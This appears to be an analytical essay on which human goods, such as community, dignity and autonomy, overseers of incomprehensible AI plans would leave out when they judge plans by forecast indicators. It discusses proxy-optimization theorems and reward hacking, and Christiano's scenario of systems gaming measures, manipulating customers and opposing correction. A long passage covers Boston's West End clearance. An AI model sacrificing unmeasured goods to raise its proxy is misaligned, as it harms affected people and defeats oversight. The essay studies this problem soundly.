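# Which human goods overseers of incomprehensible AI plans would most likely drop

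## The review problem and six goods at risk

In human oversight of AI planning, an AI system proposes a course of action, and people or bodies called overseers approve or reject it before another system carries it out. Programmers already do this on a small scale when they read an AI system's proposed change to some code before accepting it. AI researchers also discuss human oversight for much larger matters, up to the running of companies and governments, where the overseers may not be able to follow the plan well enough to judge it. They would then most likely have to judge a forecast of the plan's effects on income, health, safety and public approval instead. Such measured or predicted quantities, which stand in for things people care about, are indicators. A good that matters to people but has no indicator in the review is an omitted good, and the question is which goods those would be.

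### Why overseers would fall back on forecasts

Open agency designs, such as Eric Drexler's and the one davidad describes in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, are based on splitting the work between proposers, reviewers and executors. The split gives people a clear chance to reject a plan, but it doesn't enable them to understand it.

An incomprehensible plan is one whose steps or results its overseers cannot follow well enough to judge directly. It may simply be too long, or it may rest on reasoning that none of them can check. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was then at OpenAI, described the resulting choice on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In his example, an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see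 whether the consequences are good, or they can refuse because they do not understand it and permanently give up many things the AI could do for them.

Refusing an AI's plans gets harder when others accept them. In the same interview, Christiano says that people cannot take it slow because other people are not taking it slow. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman expects strong economic incentives to hand decisions to AI systems, which can decide faster than people and do not need the same kinds of pay and motivation. He thinks the pressure might reach militaries and governments as well as companies.

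Signing off on an accelerator and waiting for results works fairly well, because the machine either finds particles or doesn't. A plan for a whole region has consequences that unfold over decades and are hard to reverse, so overseers will want forecasts before they approve it. Somebody has to choose which quantities to forecast. Overseers could ask for richer material, such as simulated footage of daily life under the plan, but somebody would still have to choose the scenes.

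The premise could be wrong. Christiano's research at the time, iterative amplification, has the human overseer use several copies of the current AI system as assistants, so that together they stay ahead of the system in training. If that works, the assistants could explain plans to people, who would then rely less on summary figures. But Christiano grants that the human's role becomes "kind of minimal" by the end of such training, so it is unclear how much people would understand.

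### A region on one page

Take an invented case. An AI system proposes a fifteen-year plan for a region of two million people. The plan consists of 40,000 linked measures on housing, transport, schools, clinics and jobs, and the regional assembly cannot work out how they interact. What the assembly can read is a summary page:

| Indicator | Today | Forecast for year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Median household income | €31,000 | €38,000 |
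| Life expectancy | 80.9 years | 83.2 years |
| Reported crimes per 1,000 residents | 52 | 35 |
| Average life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.2 |

Suppose too that the forecasts are honest and accurate. The assembly would probably approve, and on these figures it would be odd not to.

Two very different regions fit the page, and an assembly member who has only the page cannot tell which one the plan would produce. In one, the towns are much as they were, only richer and healthier, and residents decided most of the changes in local meetings. In the other, the plan has moved a third of households out of the old towns and into new housing near the clinics. Software assigns jobs and school places, and appeals go to more software. Old people who used to see their neighbours now talk mostly to a companion program, and they like it. Joiners and nurses follow instructions on a screen. Here too,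 incomes are up, people live longer, crime is down, and the survey result is 7.2.

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2012) makes a similar complaint about gross domestic product (GDP). GDP does not show how a particular woman's circumstances have affected her ability to enjoy good health, work on terms of mutual respect with other workers, take part in politics and have a sense of her own worth. A satisfaction survey would not show this either. In a 2002 paper quoted in Philosophy Break's *Beyond Money*, Nussbaum asks what the woman is "actually able to do and be", rather than how satisfied she is or what resources she commands.

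An indicator can also misreport what it stands for. Christiano's *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could go wrong gradually, contrasts easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crimes or improving reported life satisfaction, with the harder goals they resemble, preventing crime and helping someone live a good life. A police force that makes complaints tedious to file will lower its reported crime figure. Still, safety is at least measured, and an overseer who distrusts the number can demand a better one. Overseers are much less likely to demand a better measure of neighbourliness, because it was never measured at all. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between easy and hard goals, because it allows a search over a huge number of strategies for achieving whatever people can measure. A formal result, which holds under certain conditions, describes what such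 a search does to attributes missing from the objective.

The habit is much older than AI. Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, followed the Vietnam War through statistics such as enemy body counts. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich named the McNamara fallacy after him in a 1971 speech. People who commit it first measure what they can easily measure. They then disregard the rest or give it an arbitrary number, presume that it is not very important, and finally say that it does not exist. In early 1962 Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general, reportedly told McNamara that his list of metrics needed an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. When Lansdale answered that it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, McNamara rubbed it out.

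Yankelovich accepted the first step, and officials now get explicit warnings about the later ones. In a handbook chapter on measuring public administration, the World Bank tells them to protect space for judgement and deliberation, because measurement cannot capture everything that matters and any choice of measures creates incentives to neglect what is left out. This advice is sound for an official who can visit the school or the clinic, but overseers of an incomprehensible plan have far less to base their judgement on.

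### Six goods, and where such lists come from

To philosophers, a good is something worth having for its own sake in a human life. Natural-law theorists, who derive rules of conduct from goods they think all people can recognise, have drawn up many lists of them. *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, last revised 2025) presents several of these lists. The best known is John Finnis's list from 1980, which includes life, knowledge, aesthetic appreciation, play, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

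In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) starts by asking what a decent state must secure for every citizen, up to some threshold, for their lives to be worthy of human dignity. Her answer is ten central capabilities, or real opportunities to do or be something: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; concern for other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. Both lists include life, and neither includes income, although income is at the top of the invented summary page.

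Six goods that such a page would leave out recur in these lists or close to them:

- Community is membership of a lasting group whose members know one another, share places or customs, and can count on one another. Mark Murphy's natural-law list of 2001 pairs it with friendship.
- Dignity is the standing of a person whose worth equals anyone else's and whom institutions must treat with respect. Nussbaum puts it under affiliation and also derives the whole list partly from it, while admitting that the notion is vague until related ideas give it content. None of the natural-law lists in the encyclopedia has it by name.
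- Autonomy is the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and to make real choices in line with it, including a say in the political decisions that govern that life.
- Relationships are attachments between particular people who care for one another and would grieve at one another's absence.
- Craft is the exercise of a skill that a person has built up through practice and uses to do something well. According to NLNRAC's *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, from an online archive on natural law, Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle count "skilled work and play" as a single basic good.
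- Meaning is a person's well-founded sense that their life or work has a point. Of the lists in the encyclopedia only Jonathan Crowe's, from 2019, includes it.

Overseers would find no authoritative checklist of human goods. Other lists would add beauty, play, religion or contact with the natural world, which are also absent from the assembly's page, and a religious community might well put worship ahead of all six goods. The lists also change. *Vignettes of insight*, an article in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence*, notes that Finnis now treats play and beauty as parts of knowledge and of "excellence in performance". Whether work is a basic good is in dispute, since it may matter to people only psychologically and as a means to other things. Nussbaum calls her ten capabilities a proposal and invites argument over each.

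### Why these goods resist measurement in advance

Somebody has to state a procedure for measuring a good and forecast the result before the good can appear on the summary page. Five features of a good make this hard.

The plainest reason a good goes missing from a review is that it has no agreed unit. Life expectancy is measured in years and income in money, but dignity has no standard unit, and two competent people could build scales for it that rank the same two regions in opposite orders. Philosophers often make a stronger claim. Nussbaum holds that no single numerical scale can represent the central capabilities without distortion, and that a nation cannot make up for a shortage of one by supplying a large amount of another or by handing out money. Finnis, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that distinct instances of basic goods are incommensurable, meaning that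 none has more, less or equal value compared with another. But incommensurability alone cannot explain why a good goes missing, because it applies to life as well. Reviewers can count years of life without agreeing what a year is worth in friendship, but they leave out dignity because it has no unit of its own.

Some goods belong to a group and not to its members individually. Income, health and satisfaction figures start from persons or households, which statisticians then add up or average. If a plan scatters a village and every villager gets a better flat, every household's record improves, but no record shows the loss of the village. Nussbaum's list helps less here than one might expect, because *Creating Capabilities* assigns capabilities first to individual persons and only derivatively to groups. Starting with individuals guards against a mistake many nations have made, which is to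 treat the family as a single unit for policy to support without examining the separate capabilities of the people in it. But it also makes shared goods harder to see.

A process-dependent good depends on how a result came about and who produced it. Autonomy is the clearest case. Nussbaum borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a person who is fasting and a person who is starving score the same on an indicator of nutrition, but the person who is fasting could eat. For the same reason, Nussbaum sees a huge moral difference between making people live healthily and giving them the means to be healthy if they choose, even though life expectancy might be the same. Craft is also process-dependent, since a machine-made chair may be as good as a joiner's even though nobody exercised the joiner's skill to make it.

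Adaptation, in which people adjust their wants and reports to what they have, makes surveys less reliable for detecting a loss. It is one reason to agree with Nussbaum that we should not derive value from existing preferences, which may be distorted. Satisfaction can also be high without adaptation. Nussbaum suggests that many people with severe cognitive disabilities might have been satisfied without any education that developed their minds. A satisfaction score would then have given no reason to open the public schools to them. The court cases that did open the schools relied at crucial points on dignity.

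The loss of a good may also appear late. Detection lag is the time between the loss and the first evidence that makes reviewers accept it. Christiano points out that trial and error is powerful for goals that people can easily measure over short periods. But the planners of a fifteen-year scheme could not learn from a loss that takes twenty years to appear until the scheme was over. Part of the lag can come from people not recognising a loss as a loss. Nussbaum observes that for many centuries people failed to see that bodily integrity includes a wife's freedom to refuse sex with her husband. Better instruments would not have shortened that lag much, because someone first had to argue for including that freedom.

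A good can have several of these features at once. A review may also leave out a good because the available measure costs too much or because whoever wrote the brief preferred not to know.

### Comparing the cases

Nobody has yet overseen a whole society's plans in this way, so the evidence has to come from smaller reviews in which people judged a plan, a product or a policy by its indicators. Some of these reviews concern AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Comparing the clearance of a neighbourhood with the release of a chatbot requires asking the same questions about both: who reviewed what, which indicators they had, what they left out, whether they left it out for one of the five reasons or for another, and when and how the loss showed. The answers about timing are the least reliable. A case gets into the literature because somebody eventually noticed the loss, so known cases will make detection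 look quicker and more certain than it is.

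## What optimization does to a good the review leaves out

An assembly that approves a plan from a page of indicators can often reasonably hope that goods missing from the page will stay roughly as they are if the planner is weak, because a weak planner does not change much. A strong planner, however, searches for anything it can give up to improve the indicators, and an omitted good is the easiest thing to give up because losing it does not affect them.

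### A planner with an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works this out in a small mathematical model. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute people care about. True value, U, goes up whenever any attribute goes up. A constraint, C, limits which states are possible. C also goes up with every attribute, so having more of anything uses some of a shared resource, such as money, land or hours in the day. Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

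People cannot list all L attributes, so they give the planner a proxy objective that counts only J of them. The planner changes the world step by step, stays within the constraint, and gets as close as it can to the highest possible proxy score. These are the model's only assumptions about how the planner works.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor in that state. Suppose one were still above its floor. The planner could lower it slightly without changing the proxy score, then use the shared resource this freed to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the score, so the planner had not yet reached the highest score.

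This argument does not use U, so it holds however much people care about the omitted good. It also holds however accurate the forecasts are, and the planner need not be hostile to the good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not find the theorem surprising, and they note that the final state may not be bad. If the minimum level of friendship were close to today's level, a plan could reduce friendship to that minimum and people would hardly notice.

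### Four attributes in numbers

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True value is A+B+C+D. The squares of the four may sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise A+B.

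Suppose the system starts from a simple chronological feed that scores 1 on A and B and 7 on C and D, and that it then raises A and B evenly:

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy (A+B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Both totals rise in the first half of the table. Even a reviewer who could observe true value would have no reason to object at that point, and a pilot scheme that stopped there would look like a success by both measures. After (5, 5, 5, 5) the proxy keeps rising while true value falls. At (7, 7, 1, 1) people are exactly as well off as at the start, although the proxy is seven times as high. The last step raises the proxy by 0.14 and lowers true value by almost 1.9 points.

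True value starts to fall because the exchange rate between the attributes changes. At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only a seventh as much. By (7, 7, 1, 1), it reduces diversity by seven times as much, but the system keeps making the trade because its objective doesn't include diversity. A different proxy would not help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the result for every possible pair of the four attributes, and optimizing any pair eventually reduces true value.

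### How much depends on the floor

In the table, people end up less than two points below where they began. The loss is small because the system gains nothing by going below zero. Negative numbers also use up the budget once they are squared.

Theorem 2 deals with much lower floors. For any level of true value u, however terrible, the planner will eventually bring true value down to u or below if the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition, meaning that each extra unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less and less value,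 until it adds almost none.

The proof works much like the first one. Because the set is compact, some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. If the floor allows the omitted attribute to be lowered further from that state, spending the freed resource on the proxy gives a new state that scores higher than any state worth u or more. A planner that gets close enough to the highest possible score must therefore end in a state worth less than u.

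The philosopher Neth accepts the mathematics in *Against Proxy Optimization* but thinks compactness is the wrong condition. The result shows only that optimization would be terrible if floors were low, and they may not be. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, both have a floor of zero, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A planner told to maximise happiness alone ends at 4.25 for happiness and 0 for beauty. If the world began at 3 and 3, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it began at 2 and 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth writes of this second case, "The lower bound rescues us." Compactness also rules out any account of value that limits how bad things can get, although optimizing a proxy can obviously leave people worse off in such a world too.

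Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is easier to apply to real goods. It holds if some omitted good is above its floor today and every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than today. With Theorem 1, this implies that the planner will eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender does not meet it, because with only diversity at zero, the other three attributes could reach 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, which is above today's 16. True value still falls below 16 because well-being goes to zero as well.

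Actual Balance also requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and the ranking can be incomplete. So someone who agrees with Nussbaum that no single scale can represent all the central capabilities can still accept Actual Balance.

An assembly in the invented region of two million people could debate the condition by asking whether any level of income, health and safety would make up for losing a given good entirely. Most people would probably say no for relationships and autonomy. Craft is less clear, since plenty of people would give up joinery for five more years of life. Many countries' laws set some floor for dignity and autonomy, for instance through a right to appeal against an official decision, but no law stops the number of neighbours a person knows from falling to zero.

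These results concern the end state. Neth notes that predicting how fast a planner will get there would require further assumptions about the path. An assembly looking at year 15 of a plan therefore could not use the model to determine whether that year comes before or after the peak in the table. The pattern does appear outside toy examples. Neth cites a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found similar curves when they used reinforcement learning to optimize against a simplified reward model.

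### Correcting the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that people revise the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value people gain for each unit of resource the planner spends on it. At the start of the recommender example, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so it makes sense to pursue revenue. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1, and a person who could see this would stop the system there. If the planner wastes nothing and does not move faster than people can react, regular revisions guarantee an improvement at each step. If the planner can also hold every attribute outside the current proxy constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

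Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, when they used a proxy because they could not do that. A less demanding policy is to let the planner run until things seem to be getting worse and then switch it off. People would still have to know whether true value was rising or falling, which is difficult when the effects come late or when something else, such as a natural disaster, is also making life worse.

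A plan is harder to correct than a recommender. A recommender changes the world as it optimizes, so users live through the good stages in the first half of the table and may notice when they end. A planner can do its whole search on a computer before anyone votes, so the assembly receives only the final result and nobody experiences the earlier stages.

### From employees to whole societies

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) described a similar effect among employees almost three decades earlier, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, work consists of several tasks, and if pay depends on the ones an employer can measure, effort shifts towards those and away from the others. This can explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, even when they have good, objective measures of output and staff who respond strongly to incentive pay. Paying teachers by test scores,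 for example, gives them a reason not to spend an afternoon with a shy pupil, which they might do on a fixed salary.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the result to AI alignment, but the fixed-wage solution does not transfer well. A fixed wage works for teachers because people do much of their job without being paid for each part. The planner in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model optimizes only its proxy, so a weaker incentive would just make it do less.

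In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano imagines the same process across a society. At first, people still strongly influence where society goes by thinking and talking about the future they want. As automated systems get better at reaching measurable goals, that influence shrinks, and the proxies stop matching what they stood for. Companies, for example, start to profit by manipulating their customers. For a while people notice such failures and fix the proxies, but eventually the system becomes too complex for anyone to fix. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for some time they really are getting richer.

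Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why such a society could not turn back, and suggests five obstacles: competitive pressure, lobbying by those who profit, ambiguity about whether life is getting worse, dependence on the systems, and opposition from the systems. Of these, ambiguity matters most for omitted goods. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah writes that all the clear metrics will probably be going up, since those are the ones people can turn into objectives. One of Clarke's precedents is the British colonisation of New Zealand, where trade at first made Māori better off.

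The history of computing gives some reason to doubt this story. In the early 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig designed himself a diet using the simplex algorithm, which he had invented to solve large planning problems. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig struck vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet. The objective had left out whether a person could stomach the food, but this did no harm because Dantzig could see the problem by reading each diet before he ate it. An assembly cannot check a plan of 40,000 linked measures this way.

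A more serious objection is that an AI system able to plan for a region could probably also follow a vague instruction, such as keeping the towns sociable, without any indicator for it. Language models already act on vague requests, so it may be wrong to assume that a planner would pursue only its proxy. But the review can do the damage even if the planner does not. If several systems submit plans and the assembly always takes the one with the best figures, it favours whichever plan gives up the most of what the figures leave out.

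The alternative also matters. Clarke's example of the problem is biased predictive policing in the United States, where police departments, Clarke argues, have targets for crime but no way to make an algorithm pursue fairness. Shah replies that the alternative might be more crime, higher costs and human bias, and that it is not obvious people would choose this on reflection. Clarke accepts that an algorithm with an easily measured goal may sometimes be better than people pursuing the wrong goals. Similarly, an assembly that drew up its own plan might also neglect community.

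### Wrong weights and goods that rise together

Neth also points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cover only proxies that ignore some attributes entirely. A proxy can instead measure something that only correlates with what people care about, as step count does with health. Theorem 1 extends to this case because its proof requires only that the proxy rise with whatever it counts. For example, a satisfaction survey may track meaning fairly well today but stop once a planner finds a way to raise satisfaction without raising meaning.

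A proxy can also rise with every attribute people care about but weigh those attributes differently from how people would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such proxies using the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. It proves that, when the range of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind brings true value down to a level η or lower if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxy that rises with both scores highest when the restaurant sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

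Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist, not that anyone is likely to end up with one. The recommender example suggests that rough weights can do a lot of good. If the proxy counts all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement twice the weight of diversity and well-being, true value ends at 19.0, close to the maximum of 20. With seven times the weight, it ends at 16, where it started, and with ten times, it ends at 15.5. If the proxy leaves out diversity and well-being, true value ends at 14.1. So an assembly that added community to its page with roughly the right weight would avoid most of the loss, while a token weight would achieve little.

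The theorems also depend on goods competing for resources, but some goods help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that in multitask models, two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes that effort easier. A good the review omits can complement one it measures. Safer streets, for example, may bring people out to talk to their neighbours, so a plan reviewed only for its effect on crime could also strengthen community.

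Mild complementarity does not overturn Theorem 1, because the proof requires only that giving up some of the omitted good frees some of the shared resource. The proof fails when giving it up frees none. If streets are safe only because neighbours know and look out for one another, a planner told to cut crime has to preserve those ties. They are protected only until the planner finds a way to cut crime as much with fewer resources, perhaps with cameras, and a stronger planner is more likely to find one.

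## Community in the clearance of Boston's West End

The West End of Boston was a crowded working-class neighbourhood next to Massachusetts General Hospital. Most residents were Italian-American, and others were Polish, Jewish or Irish. In 1953 city officials classed it as a slum, using a points system that scored buildings but not community. The city began to clear it five years later. Researchers from the hospital were studying the residents at the time, so there is, unusually, evidence from both before and after the loss.

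### Penalty points for buildings

The points system came from the American Public Health Association (APHA). *Remembering the West End* (Ramsden and Smith, 2017) explains that the association founded a Committee on the Hygiene of Housing in 1937 under Charles-Edward Amory Winslow, a public health specialist at Yale. The committee decided that a healthy home needs ventilation, heating, sanitation, freedom from pests and enough room for its occupants. It then developed an appraisal method that surveyors could use to determine which dwellings fell short, by how much, and whether to repair or demolish them. Officials could map the results and select whole areas for treatment.

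According to Montana's health department (DPHHS), inspectors give penalty points for facilities, maintenance and occupancy. Zero is a perfect score, and the theoretical maximum is 600. The method is meant to keep individual opinion out of the result so that officials can compare cities.

A penalty system can record only what is wrong with a dwelling. Broken plumbing and overcrowding would add points, but nothing good about the street could take points off. A block whose tenants had minded each other's children for thirty years would get the same score as a physically identical block whose tenants were strangers.

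The planners cared about community, but they thought slums had little of it. According to Ramsden and Smith, American housing reformers had wanted since the early 1930s to rebuild cities in "neighbourhood units", each with its own school, church, playground and shops, because they expected communities to form there more easily. A well-known 1939 study of Chicago by the sociologists Robert Faris and Warren Dunham found many mental disorders concentrated in run-down central districts and described life there as chaotic. If Boston's officials had added a line for community and filled it in without visiting the West End, they might well have rated the neighbourhood poorly.

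The city also had financial reasons for the clearance. Gottsche's *Relocation* (1960), a city planning thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a city in desperate need of economic aid. Federal funds could cover part of the cost of the land, and new buildings would bring in more tax. Most of the new housing was to be high-rent apartments. The West End Museum's *The Mattapan Project* points out that the 1953 report on the West End was itself an application for federal renewal funding. The report's writers therefore had little reason to look for things worth keeping.

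Sources disagree even about the condition of the buildings. Commentary's *The Old Neighborhood*, a review of the sociologist Herbert Gans's book about the West End, reports that most were old but in good condition, but Gottsche found more deterioration there than in the two neighbourhoods beside it. A more accurate inspection might have saved some of the houses, but it would not have covered how the residents lived together.

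### What the researchers found

On 23 April 1958, after about eight years of planning, the city took over all the property in the project area. It cleared 48 acres and displaced 2,700 families, or about 7,500 people. The law required the city to rehouse them in decent, safe and sanitary homes, but no similar requirement protected their ties to one another. In a 1959 article Gans complained that relocation procedures did not even take into account that a working social system existed.

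Erich Lindemann, the hospital's chief of psychiatry, saw the clearance as a chance to study a crisis that a whole population went through together. He had treated survivors of a 1942 nightclub fire and found that they recovered better from their burns if they could grieve effectively, which depended on the people around them. His team, with the psychologist Marc Fried as research director, interviewed residents before and after they moved.

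Gans joined the team and lived in the West End from October 1957 to May 1958. He wanted to know what a slum was like and how it felt to live there, according to The West End Museum's *Herbert Gans*, and he concluded that the West End "was not really a slum". He called it a "peer group society", in which people were committed mainly to a group they had grown up with, usually of the same sex, and less to any single friend. Fried noticed that home extended into the street where friends and relatives met, while for middle-class families it tends to stop at the front door.

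After the move, interviewers asked people whether they had felt sad or depressed, how long the feeling lasted, and how they felt when the buildings came down, according to the West End Museum's *Marc Fried and the Human Cost of Urban Renewal*. Fried published the results in 1963 as "Grieving for a Lost Home". *Knowledge of the Social and Emotional Implications of Urban Renewal* (Hawkins, 1971) quotes the main figures. Of 250 women, 26% said they still felt sad or depressed two years later, and another 20% had felt that way for between six months and two years. Fried counted these 46% as having had a fairly severe grief reaction or worse. Of 317 men, 38% had long-term grief.

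These figures are rough. Asking people whether they felt sad encourages them to say yes, and there was no comparison group of people who moved by choice. Fried thought the true share was higher, because many people who denied feeling sad gave depressed answers to other questions. This is probably why the abstract of Fried's chapter describes grief among "the majority". But Fried also reports that some people were overjoyed to move and many felt no loss.

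Before the clearance, the team asked women how they felt about living in the West End. Of those who said they liked it very much, 73% later showed severe grief, compared with 53% of those who liked it less strongly and 34% of those with mixed or negative feelings. The 34% figure suggests that being forced to move is upsetting even for people who are not fond of a place. The gap between 34% and 73% is the most useful result for a reviewer, because it suggests that one simple question could have given the city a fair warning, without a full theory of community.

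### Better homes and higher rents

Relocation did improve some of the things the inspectors had scored. The planner Chester Hartman followed up the West Enders' housing in a 1964 companion study. *Current Research Relating to Relocation of Families and Businesses*, by the federal highway official George Hartman, summarises the results. Housing quality rose overall, though some groups gained much more than others, and nonwhite families had particular difficulty relocating. Overcrowding hardly improved, and families spent a larger share of their income on housing.

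An APHA inspector who visited the new homes would probably have recorded fewer penalty points than before for facilities and maintenance, and about as many for occupancy. The inspector would not have recorded the rent, because rent is not a defect in a building. Rent is easy to measure, so difficulty of measurement cannot be the only reason reviewers leave things out. Here they decided what should happen to a neighbourhood using a method designed only to judge whether a dwelling was fit to live in.

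Chester Hartman's tentative conclusion was that uprooting, the loss of familiar places and people, and the strain of adjusting "may be far more serious issues than are changes in housing status". A study in Washington, D.C., points the same way, though less strongly. Five years after the city had cleared its Southwest district, Daniel Thursz asked former residents separately about their new homes and about having had to move. Hawkins gives the answers:

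| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Like the new home better than the old one | 64.3% |
| Dislike the new home compared with the old one | 12.2% |
| Happy they had to move | 29.6% |
| Very sorry they had to move | 34.7% |

A reviewer who asked only about the homes would have counted the move as a clear success. But some of the regret had other causes. The Southwester reports that 57% were paying more for housing than before, and that the share of household heads who were not working had risen from 52% to 62%. Some residents blamed the longer distance to work, though some household heads may have retired in the meantime.

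Thursz also found that over half felt they belonged in their new neighbourhood and that most wanted to stay there. They may have built new communities as good as the old ones, or they may have adapted to having less. In either case, they would give the same answer when asked whether they belonged.

### How inspections and surveys take a community apart

Suppose ten households on a street all know one another, which makes 45 ties. An inspector scores each dwelling, and an interviewer asks each household to rate its satisfaction. If the city then moves the households to better flats in ten different suburbs, all twenty scores may improve while most of the 45 ties weaken or end.

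The interviewer could instead ask how many friends each household has nearby, and some well-being questionnaires now include questions about community. If ten households each answered "nine," the interviewer would know that they had friends nearby but not whether those friends knew one another, which is important in a peer group society. A man who moves to the same suburb as his best friend still loses the group they belonged to.

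Fried describes many people who had few close relationships in an area but still felt they belonged there, because they knew the streets, the faces at the windows and the people who greeted them in passing. A count of friends would miss this attachment, since someone like this might answer "none" to the question about friends and still grieve after moving.

A researcher could get further by asking everybody in an area to name everybody they know, and then drawing the whole network. That takes a lot of work and cooperation, and the researcher would still have to decide how to turn the network into a number, since there is no agreed rule for whether many weak ties are better than a few strong ones. The problem is even harder when an AI system has only proposed a neighbourhood, because nobody can live there as Gans lived in the West End for eight months. Overseers could at least send someone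 to live in the places the plan would change.

Community also has no clear boundaries. Gottsche notes that each large ethnic group in the West End had its own church, club and shops, but that residents also shared a general feeling of neighbourhood. Inspectors can locate decay in particular buildings and draw a line around the worst of them, but Gottsche argues that any such line would be somewhat arbitrary, and that the city could not cut out the decayed parts without disrupting social ties that ran across the whole area.

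Gottsche's history also gives a reason not to treat the community of 1958 as permanent. The largest immigrant group in the West End had been Irish in the late nineteenth century, then Jewish, then Italian. Each community had eventually shrunk and made room for another. But these changes took decades, and older residents could stay while they happened, whereas clearance moved everyone at once and left no neighbourhood for newcomers to join.

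### Places where residents welcomed renewal

After the West End became famous, some writers began to assume that people in all renewal areas felt as its residents did. Lindquist and Barresi (1970), in *Ghetto Residents and Urban Politics*, tested this assumption in Akron, Ohio, where interviewers put ten statements about urban renewal to 785 households in an area due for redevelopment. On the resulting scale, 46% had a positive attitude, 28% a moderate one and 26% a negative one, with little difference between Black and white residents.

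Many people in the Akron area had less community to lose. About 42% of the households were one person living alone. Of all respondents, 72% said their close friends lived outside the neighbourhood, and a third never exchanged favours with neighbours. Lindquist and Barresi describe many residents as "in, but not of, this area", and suggest that renewal might even be a deliverance for them.

They also argue that the most involved neighbours saw renewal as a threat. Among households that often exchanged favours, 38% were positive about renewal, against 48% of those that never did. But the first group had only 83 households, and by the paper's own test a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Views differed more clearly by age and schooling, with younger household heads and those who had been to high school more in favour.

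Another weakness of the survey as evidence about relocation is that most of its statements were about the renewal programme, such as whether it would make the city cleaner or only benefit "big shots". A person can think that renewal is good for Akron and still dread leaving home. The interviews also took place before the project had moved most people, so they cannot show how those people felt afterwards.

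Hawkins's own research shows that people outside Boston also grieved after relocation. He interviewed 61 people from black households in Lansing, Michigan, four years after a highway project had displaced them. They were better off than most people in such studies. Nearly 89% remembered some grief about moving, and 57% still felt some. Hawkins admits he was biased against relocation, and "some grief" is a much weaker criterion than Fried's.

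Even so, Akron is an exception. If the Akron area and the West End had equally bad plumbing and equally crowded rooms, the APHA method would have given them the same score, although clearing the West End would destroy much more. Officials who had concluded from the West End that slums are close communities could have made the opposite mistake in Akron and kept people in bad housing for the sake of neighbours they hardly knew.

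### From evidence to acceptance

By June 1958, when most of the buildings were still standing, Gans knew what was being lost, and he urged Lindemann to send drafts of a critical paper to West Enders and to renewal officials in Washington. Lindemann refused. According to Ramsden and Smith, many people at the hospital supported the redevelopment and distrusted social scientists, and Lindemann wanted the team to stay neutral on whether the crisis was good or bad for the residents. From 1959, members of his mental health programme helped relocation staff deal with "uncooperative" residents.

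Gans published the paper in 1959 and his book, *The Urban Villagers*, in 1962. Many planners considered him a heretic. He later wrote that his colleagues did not accept his arguments until black neighbourhoods began to protest effectively against what people called "Negro removal". By 1966 the federal government had a new programme, Model Cities, which aimed to correct earlier mistakes by involving residents in planning. The detection lag was therefore about eight years from the start of clearance, or thirteen from the slum designation. Good research existed for much of that time, but political pressure seems to have done at least as much to end the lag.

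Acceptance came too late to save the West End, but it may have helped other neighbourhoods. Boston received planning money for a renewal project in Mattapan in 1963 and prepared an application in 1964, but then dropped the project. The West End Museum attributes this partly to changing public opinion. Boyles reports on the city's website that 91% of respondents to a 1986 survey of former West Enders wanted to be able to return. A community group and a newspaper for former residents ran the survey, so it probably reached the people who missed the place most.

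### Grassy Narrows

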